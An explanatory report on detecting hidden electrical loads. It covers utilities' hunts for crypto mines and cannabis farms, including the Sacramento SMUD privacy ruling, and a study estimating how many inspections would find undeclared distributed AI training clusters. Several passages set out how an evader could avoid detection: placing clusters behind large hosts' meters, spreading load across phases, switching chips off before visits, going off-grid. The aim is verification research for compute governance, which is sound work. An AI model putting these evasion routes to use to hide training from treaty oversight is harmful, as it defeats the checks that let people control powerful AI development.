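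A modern mining machine typically draws about 3.5 kilowatts day and night, or roughly 2,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the average American household's draw at about 1.2 kilowatts, so adding one machine nearly quadruples a home's consumption.

### Unusual meter readings

The simplest test is a consumption threshold. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), in California, used one to look for cannabis growers, whose lamps also use a lot of power. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that its threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. These are average loads of 9.6 and 3.8 kilowatts. An average home with two mining machines would use about 6,000 kWh a month, so the 2014 threshold would have missed it. The 2023 threshold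 would catch a home with only one machine, but it would also catch many innocent customers. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use, and one said they had used 3,500 kWh the previous month.

Russian officials have used a relative threshold. In 2022 a deputy energy minister said that an inspector would visit any flat using more than 30% to 40% of its building's electricity, according to an *Izvestia* interview that Parshall cites. How strict this is depends on the size of the building. If the other flats average half a kilowatt each, a flat in a block of 100 would have to draw about 21 kilowatts to reach 30%, which is enough to run six mining machines. In a block of ten, a flat would reach 30% with less than 2 kilowatts, which an electric heater can use.

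The shape of the load over the day is better evidence for larger sites. Most businesses close at night, so their load factor is typically about 0.5, while a mine that never stops has a load factor close to 1. Parshall examined meter data from 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts and found that only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. A model of the American building stock gave a much lower share, about 7.5 buildings out of 492,000. The measured buildings were a convenience sample and may not represent the country, but if their rate applied to all 492,000, a 0.9 threshold would flag about 3,700 ordinary buildings.

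A flat load profile is also a better sign of a mine than of a cannabis farm, because growers usually switch their lamps on and off at the same times each day, so their load rises and falls in steps.

Utilities can also compare a customer's current power use with their past use. In 2018 the public utility in Chelan County, Washington State, found home mines by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. It disconnected customers or fined them for exceeding the rated capacity of their electrical service. This test doesn't flag a house that has always used a lot of power, but it can flag one with a new heat pump or electric car. It also requires records of the customer's earlier use, so it misses a miner who moves into a new property and starts all the machines in the first week.

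Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if mines are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a utility's 650,000 customers have mines, and a test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 customers with mines and about 6,500 without, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Combining several tests helps if ordinary customers flagged by one aren't usually flagged by the others.

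All of these tests work poorly when a mine is part of a larger load. Suppose a factory averages 500 kilowatts and peaks at 1,000. A 50-kilowatt mine behind the same meter raises the average to 550 and the peak to 1,050, so the load factor rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. If the factory pays its bill, the utility has little reason to look further.

### Electricity that no meter records

A thief's meter doesn't show how much power the site uses, so utilities draw up an energy balance for part of the grid, as a verifier could for a declared site:

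unexplained electricity = electricity supplied − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

Comparing the power a transformer supplies with the total on its customers' meters works best when it serves only a few customers. Suppose a transformer serves ten average homes, whose meters add up to 12 kilowatts. If it supplies 37 kilowatts, the missing 25 are far too much to be ordinary losses. Pole-mounted transformers for American homes are usually rated at 25 to 50 kilovolt-amperes (about the same number of kilowatts), so a theft of this size may also overload the transformer.

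The same theft is much harder to detect on a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a whole neighbourhood. A typical American feeder averages about 3 megawatts. If the utility expects to lose 3% of that as heat in the wires but actually loses 4%, its estimate is off by 30 kilowatts, which is more than the thief takes.

The utility can partly avoid this problem by looking for sudden changes instead of totals, because losses change smoothly while a mine may start all at once. Parshall tested this with meter data from the campus of the California Institute of Technology. At a substation meter carrying about a megawatt, ordinary loads caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts. Subtracting the loads that other meters recorded left noise of only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. A single mining machine would be too small to detect in that noise, but ten would stand out clearly when they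 switched on. A utility that receives only hourly readings from its customers couldn't match them to its substation data as precisely.

An energy balance can't detect a mine that pays for its power, however large, because all the electricity appears on a meter. It also can't show what stolen electricity is used for. A tampered meter at a restaurant, a wrong entry in the utility's records of who is connected where, or a broken meter can leave the same gap between supplied and metered electricity as an illicit mine.

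### British Columbia's search for cannabis growers

The best-documented use of energy balance on feeders comes from British Columbia, Canada. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police seizure data that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, or about as much as a 16-chip AI cluster with its cooling. The estimates are consistent, since 850 gigawatt-hours a year averages 97 megawatts, or 24 kilowatts per site.

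BC Hydro compared readings from customers' meters with readings from about 9,000 devices on its network to estimate where on a feeder the missing power was going. Annual theft eventually fell by more than 80%.

Very little of that fall can be credited to the energy balance with any confidence. The utility was also installing smart meters, and replacing an old meter can by itself expose or end some kinds of tampering. Police raids, publicity and changes in the cannabis trade could also have driven growers away, and Canada was moving towards full legalisation, which came in 2018. Comparing the totals before and after can't separate these causes. The energy balance probably made the search much more efficient by narrowing it to part of a feeder, but somebody still had to find the building and disconnect it.

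Even after an 80% fall, the 170 gigawatt-hours still stolen each year could have supplied about 800 sites of the same average size.

### Heat, network traffic and visits

Mines also give off heat, which a thermal camera may show as a warm roof or a hot exhaust on a building that should be cool. Ten machines release about 35 kilowatts, as much as two dozen small electric heaters. Like the drone images of data centres, however, the picture shows surface temperature rather than power. A bakery or a badly insulated house can look as warm as a mine, and the camera may miss heat that leaves through a basement or on the far side of the building. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home, as the Supreme Court decided in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a case about lamps used to grow cannabis.

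Most miners receive work from a pool and send back results, so a telecoms company or regulator can also look for connections to known pools. This method doesn't depend on who pays for the electricity or how large the surrounding load is, so it can find a few machines in a university or office block that no power meter would reveal. It is less useful if miners encrypt or reroute their connections.

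This can uncover even a small load, as it did in Jiangsu, in eastern China. In October 2021 the province's communications regulator announced that it had searched for mines through network traffic, and put their total electricity use at 260,000 kWh a day, according to a notice that Parshall cites. That is about 11 megawatts, spread across a province of more than 80 million people. Later that year, the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 said it had built software to monitor mining.

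Someone usually has to visit the site eventually, so the other methods are mainly useful for choosing which sites to inspect. Endesa, a Spanish electricity company, said in 2021 that artificial intelligence had doubled the success rate of its fraud inspections. Visits can be dangerous, and a 2018 article in *The Next Web* was about investigators looking for booby-trapped mines. A visit can also fail if the miners have already moved.

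### Malaysia

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), has published some of the most detailed figures on electricity theft by miners. It found 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally to mine bitcoin between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). Parshall cites a later article that puts the losses since 2020 at 5.14 billion ringgit.

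The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kWh, that would pay for 660,000 kWh, or a load of 75 kilowatts running for a year. Most sites therefore had more than one machine, unless they ran undetected for many years.

The number of cases grew from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to a TNB statement reported by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. TNB credits part of the increase to joint raids with the police, the energy regulator, the anti-corruption agency and local councils. The rise may therefore reflect more searching as well as more mining.

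Smart meters have helped, but they can't account for most of these discoveries. TNB detected 5,133 thefts of all kinds through smart meters from 2021 to 2025, according to an article that Parshall cites. Even if all of those thefts were at mines, they would account for only about 37% of the 13,827 premises. The rest must have been found in other ways, such as through inspections, raids and complaints from the public.

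According to *TNB loses RM4.57b to illegal crypto mining premises*, TNB has also built a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. This could help TNB find miners who move, because a new property has no history of unusual power use but its tenant may have one. It could also keep an innocent landlord under suspicion after a tenant has left.

### Crackdowns elsewhere

China combined electricity data with a national ban. In September 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, and other government bodies ordered a clean-up of mining that included analysing abnormal electricity use. Some provinces had already acted, including Sichuan, which ordered miners to shut down in June. The search didn't end mining in China. In May 2022 the University of Cambridge described an "(un)surprising resurgence" there, based on new data on where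 the network's computing power was located.

The table gives figures from official statements and news reports that Parshall cites for other countries.

| Place | Date of report | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | March 2022 | Authorities had shut down more than 100 illegal mines |
| Irkutsk region, Russia | August 2023 | Illegal miners owed more than 350 million roubles |
| Iran | March 2025 | Authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines |
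| Irkutsk region, Russia | August 2025 | The electricity supplier had identified more than 8,000 "grey" miners |
| North Caucasus, Russia | May 2026 | The Energy Ministry estimated illegal mining at 300 megawatts |

These figures measure enforcement in different ways, so they can't show which country was best at finding mines. Iran's seized machines would have drawn 720 megawatts if they had all run at once, assuming 3 kilowatts each, but they may have come from several years of raids. In Irkutsk, "grey" miners are usually people who mine on cheap household electricity. They pay for what they use, so the supplier can find them from their own meters.

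The 300 megawatts in the North Caucasus is an estimated total, which a government can calculate from missing electricity without locating the mines. With the machines and overhead assumed earlier for a 100-megawatt mine, 300 megawatts would support about 16 exahashes per second, or 1.6% of a network running at 1,000 exahashes per second. Individual mines in Russia have been found in varied places. In January 2024, *ForkLog* reported a mine with 620 devices in a parking garage in Makhachkala, and in June 2025 *Cointelegraph* described one in a truck that was draining a village's power.

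Russian grid companies are also trying newer methods. *ComNews* reported in October 2025 that the telecoms company MTS would help the grid operator Rosseti find miners. But the search can also affect ordinary customers. In July 2025 the St Petersburg news site *Fontanka* described owners of private houses as victims of the fight against mining.

### The lawsuit over Sacramento's customer lists

The best evidence about false suspicion comes from SMUD's search for cannabis. For more than a decade, the utility worked with Sacramento's police and other agencies to identify homes that used a lot of electricity. Police made requests several times a year, and SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 customers. It also examined hourly readings for certain patterns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers sued SMUD, says the utility sent police more than 33,000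 tips. That is about one for every 20 customers, although some tips probably concerned the same homes.

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, says sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. On the second visit, they told him that SMUD had reported high electricity use and accused him of growing cannabis, which he says he has never done. According to EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, one deputy put his hand over his gun and threatened to arrest him.

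The lists also left room for prejudice, because when a threshold produces too many suspects, somebody has to choose among them. Privacy Guides reports that an analyst's note on one suspicious home gave its consumption, about 4,000 kWh, and the word "Asian". EFF says that the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines on property owners in two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent. The fines don't show how many tips were wrong.

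SMUD argued that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of electricity they use. Its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) also said that a case about smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, didn't help the petitioners. In that case, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that a city utility's collection of readings every 15 minutes was a search under the US Constitution, but a reasonable one. The court added that it might have decided differently if police had had easier access to the data.

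On November 20, 2025, the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled against SMUD under a California law that protects customers' electricity data. The law allows some disclosures for an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had printed those words on the form police used for requests. The judge found that regular requests for whole zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, were not an investigation. At the hearing she described the programme as "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code", according to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026).

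The petitioners won only part of their case. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated January 8, rejected the claim that SMUD had violated the search and seizure clause of the state constitution. It also rejected the claims against the city and its police chief, and found that one of the three petitioners, the Asian American Liberation Network, had no standing to sue.

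Sacramento County Superior Court's accompanying *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) requires SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code when there is no ongoing investigation, and gave it 60 days to report what it had done to comply. In March the two successful petitioners asked for about $2.1 million in legal fees and costs, with a hearing scheduled for April 24.

The order doesn't stop SMUD from analysing its own meter data, for example to find theft or overloaded equipment, and police can still ask for records when investigating a particular suspect. As a trial court's decision, it doesn't bind other courts in California, but EFF argues that public utilities throughout the state should treat it as a warning. Searches aimed at businesses face fewer legal obstacles, because American courts give commercial premises less protection than homes and may allow inspections under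 administrative warrants, as Parshall notes.

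## Searching a power grid for undeclared AI clusters

Utilities have found cryptocurrency miners and cannabis growers whose hidden loads were only tens of kilowatts. An undeclared AI cluster could be just as small, and its owner might pay for all its electricity. Being able to find such clusters by searching the grid matters more than it used to, because developers may no longer need to train a large model in one place.

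### Splitting one training run across many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) removes most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

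Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who uses sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, linked by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. Within about two years, two such sites (about $1.6 million of hardware) could do the equivalent of 10^24 operations of centralised training, 34 sites (about $31 million) could do 10^25, and 4,706 sites (about $3.8 billion) could do 10^26. Efficiency falls as sites are added, mainly because copies of the model trained on different data diverge, and averaging them loses some of the progress.

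The limit of 16 comes from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which covers clusters with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. The draft also covers a distributed run, since it counts chips networked to work together as one cluster. But nobody can apply that rule to sites they haven't found, and Rahman concludes that a run split this way "would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means".

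These simulations go far beyond what anyone has publicly done. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.5% of 10^26. Rahman's efficiency penalties come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that physically detecting leading training runs could become impossible within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

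Parshall tested the electrical half of Rahman's conclusion using data on American buildings and meters.

### From 16 chips to 26 kilowatts

Parshall works out the load of the smallest cluster as follows:

1. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per GPU, including processors, memory and fans.
2. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, so 16 GPUs need about 16 kilowatts.
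3. Cooling adds 30% to 110%. Parshall uses 60%, which brings the load at the meter to about 26 kilowatts.

That is as much power as 21 average American households use. The cooling figure is the least certain part of the estimate. Adding 60% is equivalent to assuming a PUE of 1.6, which is worse than the industry average. The full range of cooling figures would give 21 to 34 kilowatts.

Such a load would be hard to hide in a house. It would take up at least half the capacity of a typical pole-mounted transformer, and it is about seven times the level at which Sacramento's utility reported customers to the police in 2023. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner that ran all winter. Parshall therefore concentrates on commercial and industrial customers, who have about 21 million meters.

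### Clusters with their own meter

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kilowatts on average. A cluster on its own meter would have to look like one of these, but its load factor would distinguish it, as a mine's does. Its power draw rises and falls with each training step, but a 15-minute meter reading averages out these swings, so they wouldn't hide the cluster.

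Few enough buildings have flat loads that inspectors could visit nearly all of them. In Parshall's sample of metered buildings, fewer than 1% had a load factor above 0.9, but the sample covered only buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts. That is about twice the load of a 16-chip cluster, and buildings with smaller loads may behave differently. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, the test would flag about 7,100 ordinary ones, requiring some 3,600 visits a year over two years. Inspectors should also wait for several months of readings, because 4% of the measured buildings were that flat in at least one month.

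The owner could run the chips only during business hours, but running them half the time halves the computation. The same training run would then need twice as many clusters, and each extra cluster increases the chance of discovery.

### Clusters behind a larger customer's meter

An undeclared cluster is harder to find inside a factory, hospital or office complex that already uses a lot of power. If the host pays for the extra electricity, an energy balance shows nothing missing, and the host's consumption rises only slightly, as it might with a new production line or a hot summer. Meter data can't distinguish a cluster from these other causes, so someone has to inspect the site.

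Parshall assumes that a cluster goes unnoticed if the site hosting it uses, on average, at least five times as much power as the cluster. A 16-chip cluster would need a site averaging at least 128 kilowatts, and he estimates that about 235,000 American sites qualify. A cluster of 2,048 chips would draw about 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand sites are large enough to conceal it.

Utilities would miss some clusters even in smaller hosts. Parshall tested a simple rule that flags a customer whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. He added an artificial cluster to real readings from 804 meters, most of them on campuses. After he weighted the results to resemble American customers, the rule missed 17% to 26% of the clusters in hosts that were assumed to be too small to hide them. Because there are so many of these hosts, accounting for the missed clusters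 roughly doubles the number of random inspections needed.

The rule also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no cluster was present. At that rate, the 1.22 million American accounts that use at least as much power as a 16-chip cluster would produce about 26,000 false flags. Inspectors could rule out some of them by checking records, but any visits would be in addition to the random inspections. When Parshall also required the load factor to rise, false flags fell from 17 to four, but the rule missed about half or more of the clusters it had previously caught.

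### How many inspections it would take

Inspectors don't have to find every cluster. If a run uses many sites, finding one may expose the rest. Suppose S clusters are hidden in S of N possible hosts, and inspectors visit k hosts chosen at random. Any given host is among them with probability k/N, and a visit to the right host succeeds with probability d. One cluster therefore escapes with probability 1 − dk/N, and all of them escape with probability (1 − dk/N)^S. If g is the desired chance of finding at least one, setting the escape probability equal to 1 − g and solving for k gives:

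k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need 131 clusters of 16 chips for two years. For a 95% chance of finding one, if every visit to the right host succeeds:

1. The 131st root of 0.05 is 0.9774.
2. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.0226, so inspectors must visit 2.26% of the hosts.
3. With 235,000 hosts, that is about 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,650 a year.

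For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The table gives Parshall's results for other runs and cluster sizes, assuming inspectors know which size to look for.

| Operations in the run | Chips per cluster | Clusters needed | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | Inspections a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
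| 10^25 | 128 | 2 | 8,239 | 23,464 |
| 10^25 | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10^26 | 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^26 | 128 | 18 | 1,627 | 3,254 |
| 10^26 | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10^27 | 16 | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |
| 10^27 | 128 | 174 | 181 | 362 |
| 10^27 | 2,048 | 12 | 77 | 153 |

Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer clusters. Using larger clusters doesn't help the evader much, since few hosts can hide them. If the inspectors don't know the cluster size, they must cover every size, and the totals rise to about 40,000 inspections a year for a run of 10^25 operations, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27.

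Halving the success rate of visits doubles the number of inspections when a run uses many clusters. If it uses only one or two, inspectors have to revisit hosts, and the number can more than quadruple. Nobody has measured the success rate. An owner might switch the chips off before the inspectors arrive or pass them off as ordinary servers, which would be plausible because about 116,000 American commercial buildings report having a data-centre room. A cluster that fooled one inspector would probably fool the next, so repeat visits may help less than the calculation assumes.

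#### Runs near the treaty limit

Parshall's figures start at 10^25 operations, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24. On Parshall's assumptions, one 16-chip cluster performs about 8 × 10^23 operations in two years, so two clusters could exceed the limit. The formula then gives about 91,000 inspections a year, three times as many as OSHA conducts, even if no visit fails. If half of them fail, it gives about 260,000. A single cluster would also pass the draft's monitoring level of 10^22 in about nine days. Random inspections are therefore a reasonable defence against a very large distributed run, but would do little to enforce the draft treaty's 10^24 limit.

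#### How much the training assumptions matter

Parshall estimates that 10^26 operations would take 131 clusters, while Rahman estimates 4,706. Parshall's figure is lower because he assumes connections ten times as fast, lets the evader add as much memory as the model needs, and changes how Rahman's simulator penalises copies that drift apart. Fewer clusters are harder to find, so these choices favour the evader. With 4,706 clusters, about 75 inspections a year would be enough.

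Better training methods alone couldn't make the inspectors' task much harder than Parshall estimates. Even if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency, an evader would still need 124 clusters, and inspections would rise only to about 2,800 a year. Parshall also assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak FP8 speed, whereas DeepSeek reached about 17% and Meta about 20%. An evader who did no better would need roughly twice as many clusters, which would halve the number of inspections.

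The two-year period comes from a model of how long a training run is worth continuing before a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Rahman puts this limit at 740 days under a treaty that slowed progress. At today's pace, it is about four and a half months. A shorter run leaves less time for inspections but needs proportionally more clusters, so the number of visits needed per year barely changes. Completing 10^26 operations in six months would take at least 524 clusters, and inspectors would still need about 2,700 visits a year.

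#### What would deter an evader

Parshall argues that the detection goal should depend on what the evader stands to gain. A rational evader goes ahead only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of being caught deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. Someone who expects a decisive advantage from a powerful model might accept an even higher chance of being caught. Raising the target detection rate to 99% would increase the inspections needed for the 131-cluster run from 2,650 to about 4,060 a year.

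Inspectors also have to find a cluster early enough to stop the training run. With 2,650 inspections a year, they have about a 77% chance of finding it in the first year, so nearly a quarter of such runs would get at least halfway. Runs that use newer training methods can continue after losing some of their sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together instead of one at a time.

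More clusters also mean more people who could reveal them. Parshall estimates that each needs a technician's visit about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 131 clusters. But electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice an unusual installation. Rahman considers whistleblower programmes well suited to this problem for the same reason, at least when the evader isn't a state.

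### Why automatic alarms don't scale

Utilities might find hidden clusters without visiting hundreds of hosts if grid instruments could detect the rhythm of training iterations, as a fast meter at a site can. Parshall tested this by adding recordings of real training jobs to meter recordings from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

One of the jobs fine-tuned a language model on 16 H100s. Its power rose and fell by about 2.4 kilowatts every ten seconds, roughly 9% of the cluster's load at the meter. The detector's success depended mainly on how the cluster was wired. Feeders have three live wires called phases. If the cluster used only one, comparing that phase with the other two cancelled much of the background. The detector then found the job in every hour at a meter carrying about 1.2 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts). With the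 better of two settings, it also did so at a meter carrying 5.5, close to the typical American feeder's peak of 6.5. The signal mostly disappeared if the cluster spread its load evenly across all three phases, which an evader can choose to do.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Parshall set the detector to produce about one a day at each meter. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, so metering all of them would produce about six million false alarms a month. Even if inspectors could check 2,500 alarms a month, about the pace of OSHA's inspections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 2,400.

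A stricter threshold would also miss more clusters, and the right threshold is hard to choose. Parshall tried a standard statistical threshold that should have produced false alarms in about 0.12 of the 120 hours of Berkeley data. It produced them in at least 37 hours, because the ordinary load on the line changes from hour to hour in ways the method doesn't allow for. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms at their simulated site by combining evidence over time. That works across a grid only if false alarms at different times and places are largely independent, which Parshall's data don't establish.

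Most utilities don't collect readings fast enough for this, and the US Department of Energy says that continuously streaming detailed waveforms would strain their communications and storage. The load-factor test needs only readings that utilities already have. It also flags mostly the same buildings each time, so inspectors can clear a bakery or a cold store just once.

### Where the search could fail

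Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall. They expect detection to become much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The disagreement is partly because they want to find every site large enough to break an agreement, while Parshall needs to find only one of many. When one or two small clusters are enough for a violation, his calculation supports their view.

Parshall's results also depend on his assumption that the meters in a domestic search are trustworthy. A government hiding its own training run could alter the readings or put the clusters on military bases and in state-owned factories. The counts of buildings and hosts apply only to the United States, and a country with more heavy industry might have many more places to hide a cluster. Even the American counts rely partly on a 2018 survey and a model of industrial sites.

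The search would also miss clusters that don't use the grid. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that American technology companies are increasingly building their own off-grid gas plants to power data centres. Those plants are conspicuous, but a generator for 16 chips could fit behind a warehouse. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, it would burn some 180 litres of diesel a day, which would leave records of fuel purchases.

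More efficient chips would make the search harder. Two of NVIDIA's liquid-cooled servers with four GB200 GPUs each would match 16 H100s while drawing about 15 kilowatts, including cooling. A host building would then need an average load of only 75 kilowatts instead of 128. Based on how the number of buildings grows as the load falls, the number of possible hosts and inspections might rise by about 60%. Parshall thinks liquid cooling would offset some of the advantage, because it needs specialised equipment that ordinary air-conditioning suppliers don't provide.

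Parshall's paper appeared in November 2026 and seems to have drawn no published replies yet. Its tests of fast detection used recordings from two research campuses and training jobs from ordinary clusters, since nobody has published power measurements of a DiLoCo-style run. A trial in which analysts had to find hidden test loads on a utility's feeder would be much stronger evidence.
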